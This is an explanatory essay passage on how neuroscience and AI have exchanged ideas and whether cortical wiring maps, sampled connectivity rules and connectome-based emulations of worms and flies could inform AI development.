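Developers did draw on neuroscience, however, since artificial neural networks began as simplified models of real neurons. Patel suggested to Marblestone that this was neuroscience's one big contribution, and that with later ideas, engineers seem to have come up with something that worked and then noticed that the brain does something similar. Three well-known cases show that ideas have passed in both directions between neuroscience and AI.

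Convolutional networks, for years the standard way to recognise images, were inspired by studies of the brain. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of cats. They found some cells that responded to an edge in one place, and others that responded to the same edge anywhere in a wider area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network with alternating layers of units modelled on these two kinds of cell. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a related network to read handwritten digits in 1989, using backpropagation, which did not come from studying brains. Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" lists convolution, an idea that did come from the brain, among the few assumptions that modern vision systems kept.

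Temporal-difference learning mostly went the other way. It lets a program learn from its own changing predictions instead of waiting for the final outcome. At each step, the program calculates an error:

error = reward just received + γ × (new prediction of future reward) − (old prediction)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If things turn out better than expected, the error is positive and the program raises its earlier prediction. Sutton published the general method in 1988, drawing partly on psychologists' theories of how animals learn. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys and found that they fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead, and they fell quiet if the juice did not come. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and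 Read Montague showed that this pattern matched the error in the formula. Engineers therefore had the algorithm first, although experiments on animal behaviour helped inspire it.

Experience replay is harder to classify because AI and neuroscience reached the idea at about the same time. A program stores its experiences and trains on them repeatedly. Long-Ji Lin described the technique for artificial learners in 1992. Two years later, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells in the hippocampus that had fired together while a rat explored also tended to fire together when it slept. Constantine Pavlides and Jonathan Winson had found signs of this in 1989.

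DeepMind combined all three ideas in 2013 in a system that learned to play Atari games. In Asterisk, Marblestone calls this perhaps the high point of optimism about brain-inspired AI, and describes the system as partly "a digital echo" of replay in the hippocampus and learning from dopamine. He told Patel that the dopamine findings were part of the reason DeepMind used temporal-difference learning. So evidence from the brain can give engineers a reason to pursue an idea even when they had the idea first.

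Since then, AI has borrowed less. Marblestone writes that the transformer, the architecture behind large language models, "owes little to the brain". When he spoke to Patel, developers were even leaving out the value function, which the brain seems to have and which temporal-difference methods learn. A value function estimates how much reward will follow from a situation or action. Language models were instead learning to solve problems by a cruder method that made every step of a successful attempt more likely, whether or not that step helped. Marblestone found it "kind of crazy that this is working".

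Neuroscientists now borrow heavily from AI. Marblestone says that convolutional networks trained on ordinary pictures predict activity in the visual system better than other models in computational neuroscience. György Buzsáki, a neuroscientist who studies the brain's rhythms, thinks this borrowing is a mistake, because concepts taken from AI and psychology may not match the brain's real building blocks. If he is right, researchers who look in the brain only for algorithms already known to engineers could miss new ones that AI needs.

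None of these ideas came from a connectome. Researchers found them by recording from living animals, studying behaviour or working on engineering problems. This is a reason to doubt that AI needs brain maps, but not a very strong one. For most of this history the only complete connectome was a roundworm's, and roundworms have no cortex, so researchers could not have used it to find the cortex's learning rule.

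### What brains still do better

Supporters of brain research point out that people learn from far less data than language models do. A child hears very roughly a hundred million words by the early teens. Developers trained the leading language models of 2024 on the equivalent of about ten trillion words, or 100,000 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair, since the child also sees and touches things, inherits the results of evolution, and doesn't learn nearly as many facts. But the gap is much too large to confidently attribute to these differences.

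The results of 2026 show that AI can do some very difficult intellectual work without closing this gap. The gap matters most where data are scarce or work is hard to grade. In mathematics, a proof checker can mark any number of attempts automatically. Nothing comparable exists for planning a research project, which may be one reason AI is less reliable at it. That would fit Marblestone's view that AI researchers have neglected training signals, though better graders might solve the problem without any brain data. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 controls robots better than earlier Claude models even on tasks it never trained on, so broad training can partly make up for a lack of specific examples.

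Marblestone has discussed one way to use brain data that requires no connectome. Developers normally train a network to recognise cats by giving it only the word "cat" as the label for each cat picture. They could also train it to predict the brain activity of a person looking at the same picture. This might teach the network how people represent cats and help it cope with misleading images. But labelled pictures are much easier to collect than brain recordings, and Marblestone says the idea would be practical if every iPhone were also a brain scanner.

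The brain also runs on about 20 watts, while a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can draw 700. Marblestone suggests several possible reasons: neurons are slow and use low voltages, they store information where they process it, and their natural randomness may do work that takes a computer extra calculations. He expects hardware companies to copy some of these features, which wouldn't require a wiring diagram.

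High energy use limits how many AI systems people can run, but so far it hasn't stopped the systems from becoming more capable or made them too expensive to use. Anthropic charges $40 for a million tokens of Fable 5.2's output, roughly the length of seven or eight novels. A brain emulation on ordinary chips wouldn't run on the brain's 20 watts either, because the brain's efficiency comes from its biological hardware.

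A more serious difference is that people keep learning. In Asterisk, Marblestone writes that no current AI can learn fully continuously, because its store of knowledge is fixed once training ends. Developers have found ways to work around this. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable*, Fable 5 can work for days at a time, planning in stages and checking what it has done. Developers also train new versions often, and Fable 5.2 came out five months after Fable 5. But a model that can only consult its notes may not get better at a particular job over months, as an employee does. Epoch's tasks require models to gather background that its staff already know, so this weakness could account for some of the failures, though we can't tell how many from the scores alone. The weakness is also a reason to study the brain's learning rules, but not to build an emulation whose connections never change.

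Byrnes goes further and expects language models to fall short of true general intelligence. The evidence from 2026 counts against his view, because systems descended from language models can now do work that many people thought would require something different. It doesn't refute him, since even Fable 5.2 fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee. Even if he is right, engineers may not need brain data, because he expects AI researchers to arrive at a brain-like design anyway.

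### Marblestone's concession

Marblestone is one of the strongest advocates of brain mapping, but he accepts that it could come too late. When Patel asked how long AI would have to take for the research to be useful, Marblestone replied that it was "not super practical and relevant" in a scenario like *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast in which AI takes over its own development and transforms the world within a few years. He thought it possible, though not very likely, that AI would make essentially all other current scientific research unnecessary.

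His own estimate was around ten years. He hoped that by then researchers could have stored connectomes on hard drives and compared the reward systems of a mouse, a shrew and a small primate.

He gave this estimate in late 2025, before the results described above, and he didn't hold it firmly. He said he hadn't really worked on AI since language models took off, and he didn't strongly claim that they couldn't reach general intelligence. He doubted them largely because they are so different from the brain. He would have been more confident that AI was on the right path if systems based on planning and rewards had produced the same abilities. The progress of 2026 is a good reason to shorten his estimate, because language models kept improving quickly without becoming much more like brains.

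## How much of the brain's wiring follows general rules

Maps of small brain samples are more likely than whole-brain maps to be ready in time to influence AI. But a sample can represent the whole brain only if the wiring follows rules that also hold outside the sample. Researchers have found several such rules in the cortex. Most describe averages over many neurons and are much worse at predicting whether two particular neurons connect.

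### What a wiring rule looks like

A typical rule gives the probability that one neuron connects to another. A simple version multiplies three factors:

P(connection) = p(A, B) × g(d) × h(s)

Here p(A, B) is the baseline for a sending neuron of type A and a receiving neuron of type B. The factor g shrinks as the distance d between them grows, and h grows with s, the similarity of their responses. The order of A and B matters because type A may often connect to type B even if B rarely connects to A.

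Two neurons either connect or they don't, so a connection probability describes a population of pairs. *pyRMV* (2026), which presents software for checking brain models against experiments, therefore treats each measured pair as something like a coin toss. Suppose a model gives a probability of 10 percent and an experiment finds 14 connections among 100 pairs. If the model is right, a result at least that high will occur about one time in eight, so it is weak evidence against the model. If the model is right, 140 or more connections among 1,000 pairs would occur less than once in 10,000 experiments.

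The mouse's "barrels" are a good example of a circuit described this way. A barrel is a cluster of about 2,000 neurons in layer 4 of the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch, and about 90 percent of its neurons are excitatory. According to estimates in *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex*, each excitatory neuron contacts 15 to 25 percent of the others, and each inhibitory neuron contacts 50 to 60 percent. Taking the middle of each range gives

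1,800 × 0.20 × 2,000 + 200 × 0.55 × 2,000 ≈ 940,000 connections.

The barrel's neurons form about 3 million synapses within layer 4, so an average connection would have about three synapses. A programmer could build a random network with these statistics in minutes, but it might lack important structure. When the paper came out, nobody knew whether real barrels also contain larger patterns, such as trios of neurons that connect more often than the pairwise rates imply.

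Even the basic connection probabilities are disputed. *Structural characteristics of local cortical networks wired by distance dependent connectivity rules*, published in September 2026, describes the experimental findings as heterogeneous and quite controversial. Valentino Braitenberg and Almut Schüz had argued from anatomy that neighbouring pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, connect with a probability of 63 to 87 percent, several times the barrel figure. Connections are hard to measure partly because researchers have to see both synapses, which are about a micrometre across, and neurons' branches, which can extend for centimetres.

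### Does closeness predict connection?

The simplest rule would be that neurons connect wherever their branches meet. Neuroscientists call this Peters' rule, after the anatomist Alan Peters. If it were accurate, researchers could trace the branches with ordinary light microscopes and infer synapses wherever the branches overlapped, which would make mapping far cheaper.

Kasthuri, Hayworth and colleagues (2015), in *Saturated Reconstruction of a Volume of Neocortex*, tested the rule by reconstructing everything in 1,500 cubic micrometres of mouse cortex, less than two millionths of a cubic millimetre. This volume contained 1,700 synapses and parts of about 1,600 neurons. On average, nearly nine excitatory axons touched each dendritic spine, but almost always only one of them had a synapse there. The part of the volume they analysed most closely had 7,505 touches and 1,037 synapses, or about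 one synapse for every seven touches.

The team tested whether chance could decide which touches become synapses, as a supporter of Peters' rule might argue. They had a computer shuffle the synapses among the touches 80,000 times, keeping the number of synapses on each axon and each spine the same. They then counted how often an axon had an extra synapse on a dendrite it had already contacted. The real tissue had 78 of these extra synapses. The shuffled versions typically had 52, and none had as many as 78.

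The team also followed two groups of 63 axons into the surrounding tissue. Axons in the first group had formed synapses with a particular dendrite, while those in the second had only touched it. Outside the original volume, the first group made another 11 synapses on that dendrite and the second group made one. Axons therefore form synapses more readily with some dendrites than with others, but the sample was much too small to show whether cell type, experience or something else explains this.

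*Simulation-based inference for efficient identification of generative models in computational connectomics* estimates how far wiring in the rat departs from Peters' rule, which would require a synapse in every place where an axon and a dendrite share a cube one micrometre wide. To match measured connection rates, the paper's model had to form a synapse in only about 30 percent of those places.

A larger sample showed that closeness does help predict synapses at very short range. Motta, Berning and colleagues (2019), in *Dense connectomic reconstruction in layer 4 of the somatosensory cortex*, mapped about 500,000 cubic micrometres of a mouse's barrel cortex, roughly 300 times as much tissue as Kasthuri's team. They measured how much membrane of each kind (cell bodies, types of dendrite and so on) lay near an axon, then used this to predict where its synapses would be. Within 1 to 5 micrometres,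 the predictions were fairly good for excitatory axons, explaining between 16 and 90 percent of the variation. They were much worse at 10 to 20 micrometres, about the precision with which researchers can align neurons traced by light microscopy in different animals.

So researchers can't avoid the expensive imaging. But Motta's team also found regularities that geometry didn't explain. At least 58 percent of inhibitory axons, and 24 percent of excitatory ones, favoured particular targets, such as cell bodies. Supporters of sampling hope to find preferences like these.

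### How much of a circuit could be learned

Motta and colleagues also collected evidence on Byrnes's objection that an adult connectome mostly records what the animal has learned. They looked at pairs of synapses between the same axon and dendrite, which are exposed to nearly the same activity. If the two neurons often fire together, Hebbian learning should strengthen both synapses until they are similarly large. Weakening should eventually leave both similarly small. If the two synapses differ a lot in size, neither process has run to completion.

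Of 5,290 synapse pairs, 16 to 20 percent fell in the range where large, similar synapses were more common than expected by chance. Another 15 to 19 percent fell in the corresponding range for small ones. These are upper limits because they include many pairs that would be there by chance. Subtracting those leaves only 3 to 4 percent in each range. When the team examined different kinds of connection separately, most of the upper limits were between 10 and 20 percent.

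The other 80 percent of the circuit is not necessarily innate, because the method detects learning only if it has pushed both synapses to a stable size. Motta and colleagues acknowledge that many other synapses may have been changing when the mouse died. The method also can't detect connections that experience had removed. Still, the result weakens the idea that learning has left an obvious mark on nearly every synapse, at least in this part of the cortex of one untrained, 28-day-old mouse.

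### Neurons that respond alike

The best-supported rule in the MICrONS data is that excitatory neurons with similar responses tend to connect. Ding and colleagues studied 148 neurons whose axon reconstructions people had corrected by hand, along with 4,811 of the neurons those axons contacted. Because the mouse had seen only six clips often enough for reliable comparisons between neurons, the team trained an artificial network, which they call a digital twin, to predict how each recorded neuron would respond to any video. After checking this method in other mice, they compared the neurons' predicted responses to 250 new clips.

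For each of the 148 neurons, they compared three groups:

- neurons it had a synapse with
- neurons whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of its axon but had no synapse with it
- neurons in the same region whose dendrites never came that close

The connected neurons had the most similar responses, followed by the near misses and then the more distant neurons. This suggests that an axon tends to travel among the dendrites of neurons that respond like its own, and preferentially forms synapses with the most similar of them. The pattern held within the primary visual cortex and the higher visual areas, and in both directions between them, which is good evidence for Vogelstein's cautious claim that areas serving the same sense share wiring rules.

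The digital twin also separated what a neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds. Both helped predict which dendrites an axon would run beside, but only the first helped predict which of those dendrites it would connect to. Neurons that received input from the same cell also resembled one another more than the pairwise rule could explain.

These effects are reliable but small. Within the primary visual cortex, there was roughly one synapse for every millimetre that an axon and a dendrite ran side by side, so even similar neurons that pass close together usually don't connect. Similarity also had a correlation of only 0.032 with synapse size, a rough measure of strength, so it accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in size. The true effect on whether neurons connect is probably larger than measured, because missing branches would have made some connected pairs look unconnected.

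Ding and colleagues then trained a simple artificial network of 1,000 units to classify images. Training made similar units more strongly connected, to about the same degree as in the mouse, although nobody had programmed the network to do this. Removing these connections reduced accuracy more than removing others of the same strength.

The comparison suggests that the rule is useful for vision, but finding it in a brain doesn't show which kind of learning produced it. The artificial network learned by gradient descent, in which a program repeatedly adjusts connections to reduce the network's errors. Hebbian learning works quite differently but would tend to produce the same pattern.

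*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, a 2026 paper, found the pattern again using two new measures of similarity and 706 connected pairs. The result is therefore less likely to depend on how Ding's team measured similarity. But the pairs came from the same mouse, so the paper adds little evidence that the rule holds in other animals.

### Inhibitory cells and rare strong connections

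Inhibitory cells in the MICrONS sample connect more selectively than many neuroscientists once expected. The older view was that such cells connected to nearly everything around them, which would have made their rule very simple. Schneider-Mizell, Bodor and colleagues (2024), in *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex*, mapped more than 70,000 synapses from the inhibitory cells in a column of 1,352 neurons running through all the layers of the sample. Many of these cells favoured certain types of excitatory neuron over others mixed in among them, and some specialised in inhibiting other inhibitory cells. Reimann, Egas Santander and colleagues (2024), in *Specific inhibition and disinhibition in the higher-order structure of a cortical connectome*, also found specific targeting in this sample, along with large groups of excitatory neurons in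 which signals tended to flow one way.

Some rules govern how strong connections are more than which cells connect. In *Functional specificity of recurrent inhibition in visual cortex*, Znamenskiy, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured connections between pyramidal cells and inhibitory cells that contain the protein parvalbumin. An inhibitory cell most strongly inhibited the pyramidal cells that strongly excited it and preferred the same visual stimuli as it did. Someone with only a list of which cells connect would largely miss this pattern.

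These findings support sampling, because connection preferences between cell types should carry over to other tissue with the same types. They also add work, since researchers have to measure more combinations of types and record the strength of each connection.

*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) maps tissue that surgeons removed while treating a patient for epilepsy. The sample contained about 150 million synapses and about 57,000 cells, including glia, the brain's supporting cells. When an axon contacted a neuron, it nearly always made one synapse, but a few axons made as many as 50 on the same target. A rule that gives only the average connection strength would miss these connections, which may be among the most influential in the circuit. Nobody knows whether they result from learning.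 The sample also comes from one person with a neurological disorder, and the reconstruction is barely proofread, so it can't yet show how far the mouse's rules apply to humans.

### Differences between individual flies

Nobody has mapped the same piece of cortex at this level of detail in enough animals to measure how much individuals differ. Fruit flies allow a better comparison. Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, compared both sides of the FlyWire brain with the hemibrain, an earlier map of part of another fly's brain. They grouped the neurons by type and treated all the synapses from one type to another as a single connection.

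Only 53 percent of the hemibrain's connections appeared in the FlyWire brain, which came from a different fly. Even the two sides of the FlyWire brain shared only about 60 percent of their connections. But most of the missing connections were weak. A connection with a single synapse in the hemibrain had a 42 percent chance of appearing on a given side of the FlyWire brain, compared with over 90 percent for connections with more than ten synapses. These stronger connections made up 16 percent of the total but contained about 79 percent of the synapses.

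The strength of these connections, measured in synapses, was less consistent than their existence. Connections with 30 synapses in the hemibrain had an average of 29 in the other fly's brain, FlyWire, but a quarter of them had fewer than 13. Some of this variation was error. When the team simulated incomplete tracing and mistakes in finding synapses, about 65 percent of the differences between the two sides of the FlyWire brain fell within the range that error alone could produce.

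The number of cells can vary too. The FlyWire fly had about 2,600 Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the mushroom body, where flies learn about smells, on each side, compared with 1,917 in the hemibrain. In the group of Kenyon cells whose numbers differed most, each cell received input from fewer than six kinds of smell neuron in the FlyWire fly and almost nine in the hemibrain. The group still received about the same share of the mushroom body's input in both flies. Development seems to regulate that share, so a rule about shares would fit both flies much better than a rule about how many inputs each cell has.

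Schlegel and colleagues also couldn't reliably find about a third of the hemibrain's proposed cell types in the FlyWire brain. They concluded that most of these types probably existed only in one brain or resulted from how researchers had grouped its neurons. They now define a type as a group of neurons that resemble a group in another brain more closely than they resemble any other neuron in their own. The male fly that Berg and colleagues mapped can also be used for such comparisons. In mouse cortex, where neurons are less uniform, a rule based on types from one animal could fail because other animals may not share those types.

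### The Blue Brain Project

The Blue Brain Project, which Henry Markram founded in 2005 at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, was the most ambitious attempt to build a circuit from sampled rules. In 2015 the project published a model of about 0.3 cubic millimetres of a young rat's somatosensory cortex, with 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. Nobody had mapped this tissue, so the team measured a sample of neurons, sorted them into 55 types by shape, and filled a virtual piece of cortex with copies of them. They then had to work out the connections, but experimenters had studied only a small minority of the 3,025 ordered pairs of types.

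The method had four main steps:

1. Place the neurons in their correct layers and proportions.
2. Find every place where an axon comes close enough to another neuron to form a synapse.
3. Delete most of these possible synapses, keeping enough to match the density on real axons.
4. Give the neurons and synapses electrical properties based on laboratory measurements, then run the model.

The third step needed a more complex rule than Peters'. According to *An algorithm to predict the connectome of neural microcircuits*, the model had about 4.7 possible synapses per micrometre, while the biological density was about 0.2. To match that, the team would have had to keep roughly one in 24. When they chose synapses at random, they couldn't reproduce the number that real pairs of neurons share. So they favoured pairs that met in several places, on the theory that synapses between the same two neurons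 make one another more likely to form or survive.

The finished model reproduced a range of experiments that its builders hadn't tuned it to match. For example, changing the calcium level switched the network between synchronised bursts and more irregular activity, and some neurons fired in step with the rest while others fired independently. This shows that a circuit built from sampled statistics can behave in some realistic ways. It is weaker evidence that the wiring is right, because quite different circuits can pass the same tests. *Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico* describes a 2018 model of 45,000 neurons in the mouse's visual cortex. That model matched recordings closely only with rules linking connections to visual responses, but a drastically simplified version still did reasonably well on many measurements.

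Critics attacked the project's method of inferring connections from overlapping branches. Kasthuri's team cited this method as one reason for testing Peters' rule. Motta and colleagues went further, calling it "implausible" to infer circuits this way from neurons aligned by light microscopy, because closeness predicts so little at that precision. The project's researchers reply that their algorithm isn't equivalent to Peters' rule, because it also depends on how many times two neurons meet. They are right, but the algorithm still starts from the overlap of branches whose positions are uncertain.

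*Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* (Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues, January 2026) describes a much larger version, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. It draws on 1,017 traced neurons, so each one stands for about 4,000 in the model. Most of them came from brain slices, and slicing cut off axons and made their shapes unreliable beyond about a millimetre. The team also had to apply some measurements from mice to rats, from adults to juveniles, and from one cortical region to another.

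By then they could compare their predictions with the MICrONS map. Overlap predicted which parts of other neurons receive synapses from inhibitory cells containing somatostatin, but it failed for two other classes of inhibitory cell. Cells containing parvalbumin concentrated their synapses on and around cell bodies, and cells containing the molecule VIP targeted other inhibitory cells more than the model predicted. The excitatory cells showed no preference beyond what overlap predicted. This doesn't contradict Ding's result, because the comparison concerned cell types and parts of cells, whereas Ding's team looked at what individual neurons responded to.

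The errors affected how the model worked. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)* reports that when the researchers rewired the inhibitory cells to match the mouse map, the sources of excitation driving each layer shifted. The mouse map also differed from their rat data in the number of synapses per connection. They kept the rat figures in the main model and released both versions. The difference could come from the species, the cortical area or the microscopes, and one sample from each species isn't enough to tell which.

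### How many pairs a sample needs

Suppose researchers want to estimate a connection probability of about 10 percent to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence. The usual formula gives the number of independent pairs they have to check:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E² = 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.01² ≈ 3,500

Here p is the probability and E is the acceptable error. Researchers need this many observations for each pair of types, so the total rises with the square of the number of types. The table compares a coarse scheme of 100 types with the roughly 5,300 in the mouse atlas by Yao and colleagues. It uses the MICrONS sample size of 120,000 neurons and, for simplicity, treats every type as equally common.

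| | 100 types | 5,300 types |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered pairs of types | 10,000 | 28 million |
| Pairs of neurons needed | 35 million | 97 billion |
| Available for each pair of types, with every axon traced | 1.4 million | about 510 |
| Available for each pair of types, from the 1,433 neurons with proofread axons | about 17,000 | about 6 |

If there are 100 cell types, a cubic millimetre appears to contain plenty of data, even after limited proofreading. If there are 5,300, a perfectly traced sample would give an error of about 2.6 percentage points, and a sample with the current level of proofreading would give almost no information about most combinations of types.

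In practice, researchers would need more data for several reasons. The pairs aren't independent, because one badly traced axon can affect thousands of them. Some types are also rare. A type that accounts for one neuron in 23,000 would have about five members in the sample, which gives only about 25 pairs with another equally rare type. If researchers want a separate estimate for each combination of ten distance ranges and five similarity levels, they need 50 times as many pairs. Uncommon connections also require more data. To estimate a connection probability of 1 percent to within a tenth of its value, researchers would have to check about 38,000 pairs.

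Researchers don't need to measure all 28 million combinations. Most of the 5,300 cell types are in different parts of the brain and never come into contact, and a patch of cortex contains only a fraction of them. The connection probabilities are also probably related to one another. Storing one byte for each would use about 4 percent of the genome's capacity, and the genome probably encodes them more compactly, for example through matching proteins on the two cells. If researchers discovered which proteins matter, they could predict many combinations they had never observed. Bae and colleagues report that other researchers have begun linking the wiring of inhibitory cells in the MICrONS sample to gene expression data.

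### What a cubic millimetre leaves out

The formula assumes that researchers can see whether each pair connects, but in a small block they often can't. In the tissue that Motta and colleagues mapped, only 89 reconstructed neurons had their cell bodies inside the block, and their branches made up 2.6 percent of the total branch length. Nearly all the rest were fragments of neurons whose cell bodies lay outside the block. A cubic millimetre is 2,000 times larger and contains the whole dendritic trees of many neurons, but long axons still extend beyond it.

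Cutting out a block of tissue causes errors that sampling more pairs of neurons won't fix. If an axon leaves the block and comes back, software may treat the returning piece as part of a different cell. The cuts also remove a larger share of the connections between distant neurons than between close ones, so researchers may think connection probability falls with distance faster than it does.

Inputs from other regions are even harder to study. Reimann and colleagues point out that maps of local circuits cover only a small fraction of the inputs a cortical neuron receives. Researchers can see the synapses where outside axons end, but can only guess which neurons those axons come from. A rule learned from the block would therefore describe how neighbouring neurons connect but leave out most of the signals they process.

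Another method could fill part of this gap. Becalick, Blot and colleagues (2026), in *Barcoded Rabies In Situ Connectomics for high-throughput reconstruction of neural circuits*, modified rabies viruses to carry random genetic barcodes. The virus spreads from a neuron to the cells that send it input, so researchers can use matching barcodes to link the neuron to those cells, even when they are far apart. The method can map local and long-range inputs to hundreds of neurons at once. Researchers could use it to find where the inputs come from, and electron microscopy to see how they connect within a small block.

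The choice of location matters too, because wiring can change over very short distances. In Motta's sample, the share of excitatory synapses that came from the thalamus rose from 7 to 12.8 percent over a depth of 50 micrometres within a single layer of barrel cortex. A tiny sample from one end would therefore give a figure nearly twice as high as one from the other.

Ding and colleagues ran into a similar problem in a much larger volume of tissue. Earlier experiments had found that excitatory neurons in the upper layers of the primary visual cortex prefer partners that respond to edges at a similar angle. In the MICrONS sample, connected neurons in those layers had similar preferences, but so did unconnected ones. The team thinks the sample happened to come from a spot where most neurons prefer similar angles, which would hide the rule.

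Several smaller blocks of tissue from different areas and individuals would be better than one larger block for testing whether a wiring rule is general, provided each is big enough to contain the connections in question. A larger block would have fewer cut axons, but it would still come from one place in one animal. For the cortex, the most useful next step would be to compare distant areas, such as visual and prefrontal cortex, in at least two animals, using the same methods and cell types. Researchers could then tell whether the areas differ more than the individuals do.

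## Whether a wiring diagram is enough to reproduce what a brain does

A wiring diagram shows which neurons can influence one another, but not how each neuron responds to the signals it receives. Researchers need to know how neurons respond, whether they want to run an emulation of a brain or work out what a circuit in a tissue sample computes.

### Forty years with the worm's wiring

Researchers have had the most time to work on this problem in the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose wiring John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues published in 1986. The worm has only 302 neurons, few enough for a laptop to simulate, yet nobody has built a faithful emulation of it.

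The worm's wiring diagram leaves out most of what determines how the neurons behave, including whether a synapse excites or inhibits, and how strongly. Most worm neurons don't fire spikes, so modellers have to work out how each cell's voltage rises and falls. Neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which the worm's anatomical connections alone did not predict well how activity spread. These experiments used calcium imaging, which makes active neurons glow.

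The worm's neurons fall into 118 classes, many with only two members, so a mistake about one cell won't average out. This reduces the advantage of its small size.

One of the most complete worm models is BAAIWorm, which Mengdi Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. They gave the neurons realistic branching shapes, built the network from the connectome and recordings of neural activity, and connected it to a simulated body in a three-dimensional environment. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does. This is progress, but it is only one behaviour, and the model relied on recordings as well as wiring.

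### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu's team tried a much simpler approach on a much larger brain. They took 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire connectome and gave them all the same equations. Each is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which adds up its inputs, gradually loses the charge it has built up, and fires if its voltage reaches a threshold:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

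Here v is the neuron's voltage, V is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the input still acting on it from recent spikes. T (20 milliseconds) sets how fast the voltage fades, and τ (5 milliseconds) sets how fast the input fades. When a neuron fires, g in each neuron it contacts changes by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between them. It rises if software has predicted that the firing neuron is excitatory and falls if software has predicted that it is inhibitory. A neuron fires when v reaches −45 millivolts, then resets.

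Suppose a resting neuron receives one spike through 100 excitatory synapses. Its g jumps by 27.5 millivolts but fades so quickly that the voltage, v, rises by only about 4.3 millivolts. The neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, so it would take two such spikes arriving close together.

The team was free to choose only one value, 0.275. The other electrical values came from earlier work on flies, and the rest came from the connectome.

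To test the model, they stimulated its sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the response depended on the fly's real wiring. But some responses may depend on it less. In the fly larva, *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) finds that the gross response depends on the number and strength of connections, while the exact wiring determines how inputs travel through the network.

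The team then compared the model with living flies using optogenetics, which involves genetically modifying chosen neurons so that light can switch them on or off. They activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and recorded which ones made flies extend the proboscis.

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 types | 91 types |

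The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent, but predicting "no extension" every time would have scored 87 percent because most types had no effect. A more informative result is that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that did have an effect and wrongly flagged only one other.

Other predictions were harder to guess. The model predicted that taste neurons called Ir94e, which earlier work had linked to attraction to low salt, would discourage feeding. It also predicted that they couldn't stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar, whereas bitter-sensing neurons could. Experiments confirmed both. In a separate circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch neurons have 103 and 78 synapses onto the same cell. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, although those connections alone would suggest that both should, and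 recordings from flies confirmed this. In the model, the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect.

The model was right on 91 percent of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check. The figure falls to 84 percent without the screen of 106 types, in which "no" was usually the correct answer.

The model's mistakes show what it was missing. It failed to predict that an inhibitory neuron called Phantom promotes feeding. Phantom probably works by silencing another inhibitory neuron, but every unstimulated neuron in the model is already silent, so Phantom had nothing to suppress. The model also failed to predict that a neuron called Usnea is important for feeding. When the team disabled a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides (small signalling proteins that can act at a distance), feeding suffered, just as it did when they silenced the whole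 cell. This suggests that Usnea sends important signals the connectome doesn't show.

### Using a task to fill in the gaps

Shiu's team treated all neurons as electrically identical. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) let neurons differ and found the differences by training their model. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The connectome fixed which neurons connect and how many synapses they share. That left 734 unknown numbers, including how quickly each type of neuron responds and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of types. Without the connectome, they would have had to estimate more than a million.

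The researchers set the unknown numbers by training the network with gradient descent to estimate motion in clips from an animated film. They used no recordings of neural activity for training, so they could test the network against recordings from 26 earlier studies.

They trained 50 versions from different starting points. Experiments had established whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light or to dark, and the median prediction across the versions was right for all 32. The versions also generally identified T4 and T5, the cells known to detect motion.

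Predicting activity accurately required both the real wiring and training on the task. With the real wiring but random values for the unknown parameters, the network still predicted well whether cells prefer light or dark, but not which direction of motion they prefer. When the team trained a network using only information about which cell types connect, it predicted activity poorly. Tissue sampling may therefore fall short if it yields only a wiring rule based on cell types, because such a rule would leave out details that mattered here.

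Yet this model is also one of the best arguments for sampling. The team didn't have a complete map of the region, so they worked out the typical local circuit from data on 1,801 neurons and repeated it in 721 columns across the fly's field of view. This worked because the fly's visual system is very regular, but the cortex is much less so.

Even so, models with the right wiring, trained on the right task, did not always match the fly's brain. In real flies, a cell type called T4c prefers upward motion. It did so in some versions of the model, but in others it preferred downward motion or had no preference. The average error on the training task was 5.297 for the upward group, 5.316 for the downward group and 5.357 for the group with no preference, so the correct group did best by a small margin.

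Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that sparse wiring had helped, because a network with fewer connections has fewer ways to do a task. To test this, they built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct each one from its wiring and task. The typical correlation between real and predicted activity was 0.85 when 10 percent of the possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when 80 percent did. When they also had a rough measure of each connection's strength, the correlation stayed above 0.9. Brains are sparsely wired, so this result is encouraging for both routes, especially if synapse counts or sizes are a good guide to strength.

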